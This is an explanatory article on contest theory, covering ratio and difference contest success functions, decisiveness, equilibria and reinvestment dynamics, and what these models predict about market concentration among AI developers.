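# What contest theory predicts about decisiveness and power concentration among AI developers

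## How contest models work and what decisiveness means

Contest theory is a branch of economics that studies competitions in which rivals spend resources to win a prize and do not get those resources back, whether they win or lose. It grew out of Gordon Tullock's work, published in 1967 and 1980, on competition for government favours. Economists have since applied its models to wars, lawsuits, patent races, elections and advertising, and lately to the companies and countries that develop advanced AI.

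AI developers spend heavily on chips and researchers, and they can't recover that money whether or not it brings in customers. Decisiveness is how strongly an advantage in spending turns into an advantage in winning, and it partly determines how concentrated the industry becomes. A company that outspends its rival two to one wins only somewhat more often when decisiveness is low, but nearly every time when it is high.

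Suppose two AI developers, A and B, compete for one customer base, which is the prize. Effort is whatever each developer puts in to win it: researchers, compute (the computing capacity used to train, run and do research on AI models), or the money that pays for both. A contest success function is the formula that turns the two efforts into each developer's chance of winning. In *Contest Functions*, Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya compare it to a production function, which economists use to relate inputs to output, except that here the output is a probability and a rival's input reduces it.

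### The ratio form

The most common contest success function is the ratio form:

p1 = x1^m / (x1^m + x2^m)

Here x1 and x2 are the efforts of A and B, p1 is A's chance of winning, and the exponent m is decisiveness. A's odds of beating B equal the ratio of A's effort to B's, raised to the power m. With more than two developers, the denominator sums the terms for all of them.

| Decisiveness (m) | Odds with twice the rival's effort | Chance with twice the rival's effort | Chance with 10 percent more effort |
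|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 to 1 | 59% | 51% |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% | 52% |
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 80% | 55% |
| 5 | 32 to 1 | 97% | 62% |

When the decisiveness parameter m is 1, the contest works like a raffle in which each unit of effort counts as one ticket. At m = 5, putting in 10 percent more effort than a rival gives a better chance of winning than putting in twice as much does at m = 0.5.

As the decisiveness parameter m falls towards zero, effort stops mattering and each of two rivals wins half the time. As m grows without limit, the contest approaches an all-pay auction, in which the highest effort always wins and no one recovers their effort. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, pointed out that Frederick Lanchester's 1916 combat equations are this extreme case, because the larger force, adjusted for fighting effectiveness, always wins.

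The parameter has several names. Hirshleifer called it the "mass effect parameter", and others call it discriminatory power. Some call it the "noise" of the contest, which is misleading because a high value means little noise.

### The difference form

Hirshleifer's own proposal was a second formula, in which the gap between efforts matters and their ratio does not:

p1 = 1 / (1 + exp(k(x2 − x1)))

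The parameter k is contest sensitivity, and exp is the exponential function. With k = 0.02, a developer that puts in 20 against a rival's 10 wins 55 percent of the time, while one that puts in 200 against 100 wins 88 percent. The ratio form gives the same chance in both cases, because the developer puts in twice as much as its rival each time.

The two forms differ most when one side makes no effort. In the ratio form, a side that spends nothing loses everything to a rival that spends anything. Hirshleifer thought this was wrong for many real struggles because a country that surrenders usually keeps something, if only because finding and carrying off all the spoils takes the victor so much effort. In the difference form, a side that commits nothing against a rival's 100 keeps a 12 percent chance of winning at k = 0.02 and a 2 percent chance at k = 0.04. The difference form seems to better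 fit a developer that stops investing but still has customers under contract.

The difference and ratio forms also differ in where an extra unit of effort most increases a contestant's chance of winning. In the difference form, this is always when the two sides' efforts are equal. That suits battles, where an army gains enormously by growing from slightly smaller than the enemy to slightly larger. In the ratio form with m at or below 1, each further unit adds less than the one before. With m = 3, the gain from each unit rises until a contestant has about 79 percent of its rival's effort and a one-in-three chance of winning, and then it falls.

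In the difference form, the size of k depends on the unit of measurement. An analyst who switches from millions of dollars to billions must multiply k by a thousand to describe the same contest. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, replaces efforts with the dates at which AI labs reach a milestone and uses a sensitivity of 0.075 per month, or 0.9 per year. Gan chose this figure to make the model reproduce an assumed level of research, and did not estimate it from data. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two rival powers, with the gap as a lead in capability and k as one divided by the technological uncertainty. When both sides pause, a lead equal to the uncertainty gives the frontrunner a 73 percent chance of winning. Halving the uncertainty raises that to 88 percent.

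Close to parity, a difference-form contest behaves like a ratio-form contest whose m equals k times each side's effort, so no single m corresponds to a given k. With k = 0.04, m is about 1 when both sides spend 25 and about 4 when both spend 100. A modeller who chooses the difference form therefore assumes, perhaps unintentionally, that a given percentage lead matters more as both sides spend more.

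### The assumptions behind each form

Both formulas follow from short lists of axioms that the economist Stergios Skaperdas set out in 1996. *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts* (Yu, 2026) restates them. More effort must raise a contestant's chance of winning. If two contestants swap efforts, their chances must swap too. The odds between A and B must depend only on the efforts of A and B, whoever else competes. Under these axioms, each contestant's chance must equal some increasing function of its own effort, divided by the sum of that function over all contestants.

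One more assumption determines the function. If chances of winning must stay the same when everyone multiplies their effort by the same factor, the function is a power of effort, which gives the ratio form. If chances must instead stay the same when everyone adds the same amount of effort, the function is exponential, which gives the difference form. Yu notes that the proofs work only for three or more contestants.

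The assumption about third parties looks the most doubtful for AI products. Suppose A and B each serve half the market, and C enters with a near copy of B's model at the same effort. The axiom implies that each developer gets a third. But customers who preferred A to B have little reason to prefer C, so a split of 50, 25 and 25 is more likely. C's entry would then move the odds between A and B from even to two to one, which neither form of the contest success function allows when A's and B's efforts are unchanged.

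Yu also relaxes the scaling assumption to allow for head starts, which give a contestant some chance of winning without any effort. Suppose three contestants each have a head start of 1 and make efforts of 2, 1 and 0. Their chances are then 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6, so even the contestant who makes no effort can win. If all of them double their efforts, the leader's chance rises from 50 to 56 percent, because the head starts now make up a smaller share of the total. A model could represent an established customer base as a head start. A contestant may also get more out of each unit of effort than its rivals do, which modellers represent with a multiplier on its term in the formula. Head starts and multipliers can both make a strong incumbent win often, but they are distinct from decisiveness.

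### Luck as the source of decisiveness

The distribution of luck can explain why a contest has one value of m and not another. Suppose that each contestant's performance is its effort multiplied by luck, and that the best performance wins. Jack Hirshleifer and John Riley showed in 1992 that, for two rivals, exponentially distributed luck gives the ratio form with m = 1. Jia (2008), in *A stochastic derivation of the ratio form of contest success functions*, extended the idea to other values of m and to more rivals by using an inverse exponential distribution, for which the chance of drawing a value below z is exp(−αz^(−m)). The constant α is the same for everyone and cancels out, and the exponent m in the distribution becomes the exponent on effort.

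A contest is more decisive when luck varies less, and logarithms make this easier to see. The logarithm of performance is the logarithm of effort plus the logarithm of luck, and in Jia's distribution the logarithm of luck has a standard deviation of about 1.28 divided by m. At m = 1, one standard deviation of luck multiplies or divides performance by 3.6, which is easily enough to overcome a twofold lead in effort. At m = 5, the factor is only 1.3, and a twofold lead nearly always survives.

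A contestant's chance of winning depends on the kind of luck as well as the amount. Fu and Lu (2008), in *A Micro Foundation of Generalized Multi-Prize Lottery Contests*, show that Hirshleifer and Riley's derivation fails once there are three contestants. With efforts of 2, 1 and 1, exponential luck gives the leader a 53 percent chance of winning, while the ratio form gives 50 percent. They attribute the difference to what the luck represents. Exponential luck describes a contestant judged by its worst moment, as a chess player may lose through one blunder, while Jia's distribution describes one judged by its best attempt.

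Research fits the second description rather well. In a model that Fu and Lu take from work on research tournaments, each firm hires some number of scientists, each scientist comes up with one idea, and the firm with the best idea wins. All ideas are independent draws from the same distribution, so every scientist is equally likely to have the best one. A firm with 300 scientists therefore beats a rival with 100 with probability 300/400, or 75 percent. This is the ratio form with m = 1, and it holds for any distribution of ideas. A race to be first gives the same result if each firm's rate of discovery is constant over time and proportional to its effort.

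So m = 1 is a natural benchmark where money buys more independent attempts. This benchmark follows from assumptions and is not evidence about any actual laboratory. If the larger firm's scientists partly repeat one another's experiments, independent attempts grow more slowly than headcount, and the exponent on headcount drops below 1. If they learn from each other's failures, the exponent could exceed 1.

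A contest can also become decisive by combining many noisy comparisons. Fan, Kuang and Lu (2026), in *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players*, study two contestants who fight several battles at once for a prize that depends on how many each wins. Such a contest would arise if a company tested A's and B's models on seven tasks and bought the one that did better on most of them. If A puts twice as much effort as B into every task and m is 1 for each, A has a 67 percent chance of winning any one task but an 83 percent chance of winning a majority, provided that luck on one task is independent of luck on the others. The purchase is then about as decisive as a single contest with m = 2.25. If the company instead divided its spending in proportion to tasks won, A's expected share would still be 67 percent.

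### From effort to money

Decisiveness always refers to a particular measure of effort. In the ratio form, changing the currency doesn't affect it, since a twofold lead in dollars is a twofold lead in euros. But measuring what money buys instead of money can change it. As Jia and colleagues observe, effort is usually itself produced from other resources. Armies turn budgets into fighting capacity, and advertisers turn them into messages.

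Suppose 1 percent more money yields b percent more effort, where b is the elasticity of effort with respect to money. Effort is then proportional to money raised to the power b. Substituting this into the ratio form makes the odds equal to the ratio of the two budgets raised to the power mb, and this exponent is effective decisiveness. With m = 2 and b = 0.5, it equals 1, and a developer that outspends its rival two to one wins 67 percent of the time, instead of 80 percent if effort were proportional to money (b = 1). Fan and colleagues reach the same result starting from costs. If effort x costs x^γ, the exponent on money is m/γ, so b = 1/γ.

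AI developers spend money on compute, use the compute to build better models, and use the better models to win customers. The elasticities of these steps multiply to give the overall effect of spending on customers won. Gan, for instance, assumes an elasticity of 0.5 between research compute and the pace of progress, so quadrupling compute only doubles the pace. Customers might respond sharply to small differences in quality while quality responds weakly to spending. The contest would then be decisive when measured by model quality but not when measured by spending.

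### Winner-take-all prizes and lasting victories

"Winner-take-all" properly describes a contest whose whole prize goes to one contestant. People often use the term for a market in which the strongest competitor nearly always wins, or in which today's winner will keep winning. But a raffle is also winner-take-all, even though its outcome depends heavily on luck. *The shape of luck and competition in winner-take-all tournaments* studies contests in which one contestant gets everything, although noise distorts the output that determines the winner. Conversely, rivals can divide the prize in a highly decisive contest. With decisiveness at m = 5, a developer that put in half its rival's effort would keep 3 percent of the customers.

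*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses separate symbols for uncertainty, which governs who wins, and for what the loser forfeits, which is measured by a number W between 0 and 1. A side that wins safely receives 1, and a side that loses safely receives 1 − W. If W is zero, the loser forfeits nothing, even in a perfectly decisive race.

Whether the prize can be divided also determines what p means. Hirshleifer allowed p to be either the probability of winning the whole prize or the share won. A company that is indifferent to risk would value the two equally, because an 80 percent chance of $10 billion and a guaranteed 80 percent share of it are both worth $8 billion on average. But the structure of the industry would be very different, with one company holding the entire market in the first case and an 80 to 20 split in the second.

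We can read p as a market share when thousands of businesses each run their own tests and have their own tastes, because the random differences in their choices average out into stable shares. If they all react to the same breakthrough, one chance event moves the whole market, and p is better read as a probability.

How long a victory lasts does not depend on m, k or the division of the prize. A government could award a permanent monopoly by drawing lots, a contest with no decisiveness, while a highly decisive contest may start afresh every few months. In Gan's model, the first lab to arrive doesn't necessarily become the market leader, because customers can switch to a model released later. A victory lasts only if the winner carries into the next round an advantage its rivals cannot soon match, such as money, data or customers who find it hard to leave.

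## When rivals all keep competing and when one takes nearly everything

A contest success function gives each developer's chance of winning for any set of budgets, but developers choose their budgets based on what they expect rivals to spend. A weaker developer may spend less because it expects to lose, and the stronger one can then spend less too. Economists therefore look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of budgets at which no developer can gain by changing only its own. In an interior equilibrium, every developer spends a positive amount, so all of them keep competing.

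The simplest models assume a single contest in which rivals know each other's costs, choose their budgets at the same time and care only about average profit. Since rivals choose how much money to spend, m here means effective decisiveness, the exponent on money.

### Equal rivals

Suppose that n equal developers compete for a prize worth V. A developer that spends x and wins with probability p has an average profit of pV − x. In the ratio form, an extra dollar raises its chance of winning by mp(1 − p)/x. It should keep spending until that gain, multiplied by V, has fallen to one dollar, which happens at

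x = mVp(1 − p)

Equal rivals who spend the same amount each win with probability 1/n. Substituting this for p gives each developer's budget:

x = mV(n − 1)/n²

With a prize of $10 billion and m = 1, two developers spend $2.5 billion each, three spend $2.2 billion each and five spend $1.6 billion each. Doubling m doubles each developer's spending, because each extra dollar then raises the developer's chance of winning by twice as much.

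These budgets form an equilibrium only if no developer would do better by spending nothing. Each developer's average profit is V/n − mV(n − 1)/n², which is negative when m exceeds n/(n − 1). That limit is 2 for two rivals, 1.5 for three and 1.25 for five. With two developers and m = 3, each would spend $7.5 billion under the formula for an even chance of $10 billion, an average loss of $2.5 billion. No pair of fixed budgets is stable in this case. Either developer would rather quit, but if one did, the other could win with a trivial budget, and the quitter would then want to come back.

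Dissipation is the share of the prize's value that rivals together spend competing for it. Multiplying each rival's budget by n and dividing by V gives m(n − 1)/n. *Dissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests with Entry Costs* (Cornes and Hartley, 2002) gives the same formula for m below 1. Dissipation rises with decisiveness and with the number of rivals, and reaches 100 percent at the point where the interior equilibrium breaks down.

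| Equal rivals | Highest m at which all compete | Dissipation at m = 0.5 | Dissipation at m = 1 | Dissipation at m = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 25% | 50% | 63% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 33% | 67% | 83% |
| 5 | 1.25 | 40% | 80% | 100% |
| 10 | 1.11 | 45% | 90% | no interior equilibrium |

Greater decisiveness can reduce the number of competitors even when all the companies are equal. In Cornes and Hartley's model, contestants decide one after another whether to pay an entry fee, and only then choose their budgets. Suppose that entering the $10 billion contest costs $500 million, perhaps for a first training run. At m = 0.5, ten developers can enter and still cover the fee. At m = 1 only four can, and at m = 1.5 only two. At m = 2, a second entrant would spend as much on competing as it could expect to win, so it could not recover the fee. Only one developer enters, and it takes the prize unopposed.

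Waste can stay about as high when fewer developers enter. At m = 0.5 the ten developers spend $4.5 billion competing and $5 billion on fees, while at m = 1 the four spend $7.5 billion and $2 billion, so the total is $9.5 billion in both cases. Cornes and Hartley prove that, as the fee shrinks towards zero, fees and competitive spending together approach the full value of the prize.

### Unequal rivals

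Now suppose developer A values the prize at V1 and developer B values it at a smaller amount, V2. A might, for example, earn more from each customer. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996) point out in *The all-pay auction with complete information* that a difference in valuation can also represent a difference in ability. A developer that can produce the same effort at half the cost behaves like one that values the prize twice as much.

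The spending rule now gives A a budget of mV1p1p2 and B a budget of mV2p1p2. Their budgets are in the same proportion as their valuations, so A's odds of winning are (V1/V2)^m. B's profit works out at V2p2(1 − mp1), and B stays in only if m is at most 1/p1. Written in terms of the valuations, the condition for an interior equilibrium is

m ≤ 1 + (V2/V1)^m

Nti (1999), in *Rent-Seeking with Asymmetric Valuations*, first established the condition for unequal valuations, and Sahm (2022), in *Optimal Accuracy of Unbiased Tullock Contests with Two Heterogeneous Players*, states it in this form. The limit on m is 2 when the rivals value the prize equally, about 1.38 when A values it twice as much as B, 1.19 when A values it four times as much, and 1.08 when A values it ten times as much. The limit never falls below 1, so the weaker rival always spends something when m is 1 or less.

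A's advantage could instead be a multiplier, so that A gets more out of each dollar than B does. Häfner and Nöldeke (2016) prove in *Payoff Shares in Two-Player Contests* that two rivals who value the prize equally spend the same amount, however unequal their multipliers. If A's multiplier is twice B's, A wins two-thirds of the time, and both keep competing as long as m is at most 1.5. This limit is higher than 1.38 because A does not also outspend B. In both cases, B drops out once A's chance of winning exceeds 1/m.

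The same algebra works for any number of rivals. A developer that spends the optimal positive amount covers its costs only if its chance of winning, or its share of a divisible prize, is at least 1 − 1/m. That minimum is 9 percent at m = 1.1, 20 percent at m = 1.25 and 50 percent at m = 2. If this model described a market where a company held a profitable long-term share of 5 percent, m would be at most about 1.05. This inference is fragile because small companies often survive in a different contest, serving customers the leaders ignore.

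One can also work backwards from profits to m. Häfner and Nöldeke show that every possible split of the prize between A's profit, B's profit and wasted spending corresponds to exactly one combination of m and relative effectiveness. If two equal rivals each kept 10 percent of the prize as profit and spent the other 80 percent competing, m would be 1.6. The theory therefore rules out almost no pattern of profits until someone measures its parameters.

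Unequal valuations affect how much rivals spend as well as whether they keep competing. If m is 1 and developers A and B each value the prize at $10 billion, each spends $2.5 billion. If A's valuation doubles, A raises its budget to $4.4 billion and B cuts its own to $2.2 billion. If A's valuation doubles again, A spends $6.4 billion and B only $1.6 billion. Nti found that the weaker side cuts its spending in this way for every m that has an interior equilibrium. If the weaker side's valuation rises instead, both sides spend more.

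Spending can therefore be low in a very unequal contest. In Cornes and Hartley's example with m = 1 and a prize that both sides value equally, dissipation is 50 percent for equal rivals, 44 percent if one is twice as effective as the other and 17 percent if one is ten times as effective. Low spending relative to the prize could mean either that money has little influence on who wins or that one side is so far ahead that neither needs to spend much.

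With three or more developers, a weak one can drop out even at m = 1. Suppose that A and B pay $1 for each unit of effort, C pays $2, and the prize is $10 billion. If C stays out, A and B each buy 2.5 billion units, for 5 billion in total. A first unit would then raise C's chance of winning by one part in 5 billion, which is worth $2, but it would also cost $2, so C spends nothing. If A were its only rival, C would compete and win a third of the time.

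Whether C is excluded depends on how many strong rivals it faces. With ten developers paying $1 per unit, an eleventh stays out if its costs are just about 11 percent higher. Cornes and Hartley show that in large contests at m = 1, only the most efficient kind of contestant spends anything. If m is below 1, the first dollar is so productive that everyone spends something. At m = 0.5, C would hold 24 percent despite its doubled costs, and A and B would hold 38 percent each.

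### When no set of fixed budgets is stable

When there are only two rivals and m is above the threshold, at least one of them must play a mixed strategy, which means choosing its budget at random, with probabilities its rival can't exploit. This is a reasonable description even of a company that doesn't literally choose its budget at random, as long as its rival can't tell how much it will spend.

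Ewerhart (2014), in *Mixed equilibria in Tullock contests*, worked out what two equal rivals do when m is above 2 but finite. With m = 2.5 and a prize of $10 billion, each has an 89 percent chance of spending about $5.6 billion, a 9 percent chance of spending about $0.7 billion, and a small chance of spending even less. Neither spends an amount between the two larger figures. Ewerhart calls such a budget "halfhearted" because it is too small to beat a rival that spends heavily and larger than needed against one that doesn't.

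In this example, both developers choose the large budget 79 percent of the time and then spend a combined $11.1 billion competing for a prize worth $10 billion. About 20 percent of the time only one does, and that developer wins with a probability of more than 99 percent. An observer might conclude that the winner had been much stronger from the start, although the two were identical. On average, each developer makes no profit.

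When rivals are unequal, mixing begins at a lower m. If A values the prize at $20 billion and B values it at $10 billion, the interior equilibrium ends at m = 1.38. Between there and m = 2, A has a fixed budget and B competes only some of the time, which Sahm calls a semi-mixed equilibrium. At m = 1.5, A spends $5.3 billion, while B spends $3.3 billion with 79 percent probability and otherwise spends nothing.

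| Decisiveness (m) | A's average spending ($bn) | B's average spending ($bn) | A's chance of winning | B's average profit ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 59% | 2.9 |
| 1 | 4.4 | 2.2 | 67% | 1.1 |
| 1.38 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 72% | 0 |
| 1.5 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 74% | 0 |
| 2 or more | 5.0 | 2.5 | 75% | 0 |

As m rises, total spending peaks at $8.3 billion, when B is about to start dropping out, and then falls to $7.5 billion. Sahm shows that total spending between unequal rivals always rises and then falls as m increases. If A's advantage is greater than about 3.6 to 1, the peak comes while B is still competing all the time.

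A's chance of winning stops rising at m = 2, because from there on the rivals' average spending, profits and chances of winning are the same as in an all-pay auction, where the highest effort always wins. Alcalde and Dahm (2010), in *Rent seeking and rent dissipation*, found equilibria of this kind for a wide class of contest success functions. Ewerhart (2024), in *On the uniqueness of the mixed equilibrium in the Tullock contest*, proved that the two-player contest has only one mixed equilibrium, so the all-pay results are the only equilibrium prediction. In a one-off contest between two rivals, the predicted averages are therefore the same whether m is 3 or 30.

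Baye and colleagues give the strategies for this auction. A never needs to spend more than $10 billion, because B would lose money by spending more than that even if it won. A picks a budget between zero and $10 billion, with every amount equally likely. B spends nothing half the time and otherwise picks a budget the same way A does.

Neither side can gain by changing its strategy. If B spends $4 billion, it beats A 40 percent of the time, which is worth $4 billion on average, so B breaks even, as it would with any other amount in the range. If A spends $4 billion, it wins whenever B stays out and 40 percent of the time when B competes, or 70 percent overall. That is worth $14 billion on average, or $10 billion after costs, and A would net the same with any other budget in the range. A wins the 50 percent of contests in which B stays out and half of the rest, or 75 percent in all.

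If A values the prize twice as much as B does, it thus has a 75 percent chance of winning, even when the contest is perfectly decisive. If A spends twice as much as B at m = 5, its chance is 97 percent. The chances differ because A has no reason to spend twice as much as B every time, and B sometimes spends a lot when A happens to spend little. To win 95 percent of all-pay auctions, A would have to value the prize ten times as much as B does. The 75 percent is how often A wins the whole prize, not its share of the market.

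When three or more contestants in the auction all value the prize differently, only the two who value it most ever spend anything. But Baye and colleagues, correcting earlier work, showed that there are infinitely many equilibria when one strong contestant faces several equal challengers. One challenger may compete while the rest stay out, or all of them may take part some of the time. The theory therefore doesn't predict how many followers keep competing in a market with one leader and several similar followers.

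With three or more rivals, a contest can have more than one equilibrium when m is above 1. Suppose three equally capable developers compete for a $10 billion prize and m = 1.4. In one equilibrium, all three compete, and each spends $3.1 billion and makes about $0.2 billion. In another, only two compete, and each spends $3.5 billion and makes $1.5 billion. The third stays out because it would lose money on any budget, even though it is just as capable as the others. An equilibrium in which two developers keep fixed budgets exists for m up to 2, whereas one with all three competing exists only up to 1.5. At m = 1.6, for example, the two would spend $4 billion each and make $1 billion each. Which two compete may depend on which developers everyone expects to spend heavily.

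With many unequal contestants, it can be extremely hard to find out whether a stable set of fixed budgets exists. Computer scientists showed in 2024 that this problem is NP-complete when contestants have exponents between 1 and 2, which means no known method solves every large case quickly. The difficulty comes from the all-or-nothing choice in the last example, because each added contestant doubles the number of possible groups of active contestants. Ten AI developers can form only 1,024 such groups, so the result matters much more for contests with hundreds of participants.

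Ewerhart (2026), in *Solving the n-player Tullock contest*, proved that budgets and winning chances can't in general be expressed using only basic arithmetic and roots, though a computer can still approximate them.

Splitting a contest into many parts makes fixed budgets harder to sustain. For two unequal rivals who fight n battles at once, Fan and colleagues give the condition for an equilibrium without randomization as m ≤ 2/(n + 1) in each battle. With seven battles, the limit is 0.25. A customer that compares two models on seven tasks and buys the one that wins most of them could therefore create an unstable contest even if luck matters a great deal in each task.

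### When the gap in effort matters

The difference form gives different predictions because a contestant that spends nothing still has some chance of winning. In Hirshleifer's example, k = 0.04 and two rivals each value the prize at 100. When their efforts are equal, spending one more unit raises a rival's own chance of winning by k/4, or 1 percentage point. That gain is worth 1, the same as the unit costs, and at any other pair of efforts the gain is smaller. So neither side spends anything, and each expects 50. Hirshleifer called this outcome peace. It can never be an equilibrium in the ratio form, because if one side spent nothing, the other could win the whole prize with the smallest effort.

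He then raised A's valuation to 400. A now spends 65.8 and wins with a probability of 0.933. B spends nothing but still earns an average profit of 6.7, because it has a 0.067 chance of winning without spending. With the same valuations in the ratio form at m = 1, A would spend 64, B would spend 16, and A would win 80 percent of the time. A spends almost the same amount in both cases, but B competes only in the ratio form.

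In the difference form, a side may submit even when its disadvantage is small. If A values the prize at 110 and B at 100, A spends about 16 and B spends nothing, but B still has a 35 percent chance of winning. B spends nothing because an extra unit of effort would raise its chance of winning by the same amount as it would raise A's, and B values the prize less. When the extra unit is just worth its cost to A, it is worth less than its cost to B. The number of companies still investing would therefore be a poor guide to how the prize is divided.

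Ewerhart and Sun's *The n-player Hirshleifer contest* extends the analysis to any number of contestants. When luck has a large or moderate influence, at most one of them spends anything. In the ratio form, by contrast, every rival competes when m is low. A modeller who assumes that luck matters a lot will therefore find either at most one active developer or many, depending on the formula they choose.

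More decisive difference-form contests bring back competition, but spending becomes erratic. Ewerhart and Sun proved in *Equilibrium in the symmetric two-player Hirshleifer contest* (2018) that two equal rivals have a single equilibrium, in which each chooses at random among a finite number of budgets, including zero. Both are certain to spend nothing only while the prize is worth no more than 4/k, which is 100 in Hirshleifer's example. A more valuable prize can therefore start a race between rivals who had both spent nothing, whereas in the ratio form it raises everyone's spending in proportion and doesn't change their chances of winning.

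Two changes to the difference form can keep unequal rivals active. Hirshleifer noted that both sides may spend if each further unit of effort costs more than the last, as it might for a developer bidding for scarce chips. *Relative difference contest success function* (2015) proposes a formula that measures the gap between the rivals' efforts in proportion to those efforts, rather than in absolute terms. Both rivals then spend something in any equilibrium without randomization, and whether one exists no longer depends on the size of the prize. One-sided submission therefore depends on particular assumptions about costs and scale, as well as on the idea that a side can win without trying.

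### When a leader's effort encourages the laggard

In the ratio form, the stronger side discourages the weaker side by spending more, because each extra unit from the weaker side then adds less to its chance of winning. Suppose m is 1 and B spends 10 against A's 20. One more unit from B raises its chance of winning by about 2.2 percentage points. If A goes up to 30, the same unit adds only about 1.9 points. Sorokin and Matros (2026) call this suppression in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* and show that it holds in the ratio form for every value of m. They propose a model that also allows the reverse, empowerment, in which extra effort by the side that is ahead makes the other side's effort more productive.

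In a patent race where patents are strong and firms can keep their secrets, a leading firm's research mainly strengthens its own control of the technology. If rivals can copy its products or hire its staff, the same research also makes their own spending more effective. AI developers could be in either position, depending on how much competitors can learn from a leader's work.

In the model, A's chance of winning is

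p1 = 1/2 + (x1 − x2)(c − b(x1 + x2) + ax1x2)

The positive constants b and c set the ordinary returns to effort. The constant a sets the feedback between the two sides, which is suppression when a is positive and empowerment when a is negative. Formulas of this kind can give values below 0 or above 1, so Sorokin and Matros restrict them to that range and work out when doing so leaves the equilibrium unchanged.

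Effort is highest at a moderate degree of suppression. With b = c = 1 and a cost of 0.5 per unit, each of two equal rivals chooses an effort of 0.21 at a = −2, 0.25 at a = 0 and 0.5 at a = 2. Above a = 2, no fixed effort is stable, so the rivals randomize, and by a = 4 their average effort is back to 0.25. As with Sahm's unequal rivals, the contest is most wasteful at the edge of the range where both sides still choose a fixed effort.

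Under empowerment, a side that falls behind invests more, whereas under moderate suppression it invests less. This is a reason to doubt that a leader's spending must drive its rivals out, even where spending strongly affects who wins. But the evidence is purely theoretical, and the two sides in the model are equally capable and end up making the same effort or randomizing around the same average. Sorokin and Matros also stress that their model is static, so "ahead" means spending more, not having moved first or won an earlier round.

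## What decisiveness does when winners reinvest their gains

AI developers compete again with each new generation of models, and they can spend what they earned from the last one. Suppose that developers A and B divide each round's revenue according to the ratio form, and that each then spends all its revenue on the next round. If A starts with a budget of R1 and B with R2, their revenues are in the ratio (R1/R2)^m, and these revenues are their next budgets. Each round therefore raises the ratio of budgets to the power m, which multiplies its logarithm by m:

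log(lead after t rounds) = m^t × log(initial lead)

Here m is again effective decisiveness, the exponent on money. The table follows a developer that starts with 1.5 times its rival's budget.

| Decisiveness (m) | Lead after 1 round | Lead after 3 rounds | Lead after 6 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.22 to 1 | 1.05 to 1 | 1.01 to 1 |
| 0.9 | 1.44 to 1 | 1.34 to 1 | 1.24 to 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
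| 1.1 | 1.56 to 1 | 1.72 to 1 | 2.05 to 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.84 to 1 | 3.9 to 1 | 101 to 1 |

Leads shrink when m is below 1 and grow when it is above 1, but they change slowly when m is close to 1. At m = 1.1, a lead of 1.5 to 1 takes 19 rounds to reach 10 to 1, compared with five rounds at m = 1.5. If a round lasted a year, an industry with m = 1.1 could look stable for several years.

This threshold is lower than the one for a one-off contest, where two equal rivals both keep competing up to m = 2. At m = 1.5, two equal developers would each choose a positive budget, but if one got slightly ahead and both reinvested everything, the gap would keep widening.

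The example depends on the rivals sharing each round's revenue. If one of them took it all, the other would have nothing to spend in the second round, even if m were close to zero. The threshold also depends on A and B being alike in everything except their budgets. When m is below 1, a lead that came from luck shrinks over time, but a lasting advantage can still produce a very unequal market. If A always gets twice the odds that its spending alone would give it, perhaps because it has a better distribution network, the ratio of budgets settles at 2^(1/(1 − m)), which is 4 to 1 at m = 0.5 and 32 to 1 at m = 0.8.

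A leader can also lose its position by reinvesting a smaller share of its revenue than its rival does. If m = 1.5 and A pays a fifth of its revenue to shareholders while B reinvests everything, A's lead grows only if it starts above about 1.56 to 1. A lead of 1.5 to 1 shrinks to 1.47 to 1 in the next round and continues to fall.

Durable assets slow these changes but don't move the threshold. If developers replace only a fifth of their resources each round, a small lead at m = 1.5 grows by about 10 percent per round instead of 50 percent.

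### Leaked knowledge and outside finance

The example also assumes that B learns nothing from A. If B could copy enough of A's work before each round to close a quarter of the gap between their efforts, B's 100 units against A's 150 would count as 112.5. A's effective lead would then be 1.33 to 1 instead of 1.5 to 1.

If leakage lets B close a fraction s of the gap with A, a small lead grows only when m(1 − s) is greater than 1. The threshold for m rises from 1 to 1.33 when B closes a quarter of the gap, and to 2 when it closes half. Leakage also limits how large a lead can become, because B always competes with at least a fraction s of A's effort. When B closes a quarter of the gap, A's budget settles at 2.2 times B's if m is 1.5, and at 9 times B's if m is 2.

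Outside finance can have a similar effect. Suppose investors give each developer $25 for every $100 the two earn between them, regardless of who is ahead. At parity, a third of each budget then comes from investors, and small leads grow only if m exceeds 1.5. If investors provided half of each budget, the threshold would be 2. B survives even above the threshold. At m = 2, with investors giving each developer $25, A's budget settles at 3.7 times B's, and B keeps 7 percent of the revenue.

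The effects of these two forces multiply. If a quarter of the gap leaks and investors provide a third of each budget, m must exceed 2 for a small lead to grow.

But investors don't have to treat rivals equally. If they fund developers in proportion to revenue, the threshold stays at 1. If they favour the leader, so that 1 percent more revenue brings 1.2 percent more total budget, the threshold falls to 0.83. Investors can therefore rescue laggards or speed up their decline, depending on whom they back.

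### Production, fighting and survival

*Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (Hirshleifer, 1995) studies rivals who must divide their resources between production and fighting. Production creates income from the resources they hold, while fighting lets them take resources from others or defend their own. Hirshleifer defines anarchy as a system in which participants can seize and defend resources without any authority above them. His examples in a 2009 chapter version include relations between states, gang warfare in Prohibition-era Chicago and the territories of animals.

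Anarchy in this sense can be orderly, with each side fighting enough to hold its ground and using the rest of its resources for production. Hirshleifer found that this order lasts only if decisiveness is low enough for the returns to fighting to diminish strongly, and if everyone's income stays above the minimum needed to survive.

Suppose two countries hold 60 and 40 units of land and each devotes a quarter of its land to supporting an army, so their armies are in the ratio 1.5 to 1. If the fighting redivides the land according to the ratio form, the larger country's lead shrinks when the decisiveness parameter m is below 1 and grows when m is above 1. According to *The stability of anarchy and breakdown of production* (Hausken, 2006), the combination of fighting and production in Hirshleifer's model breaks down abruptly when decisiveness is too high, in the range above 1.

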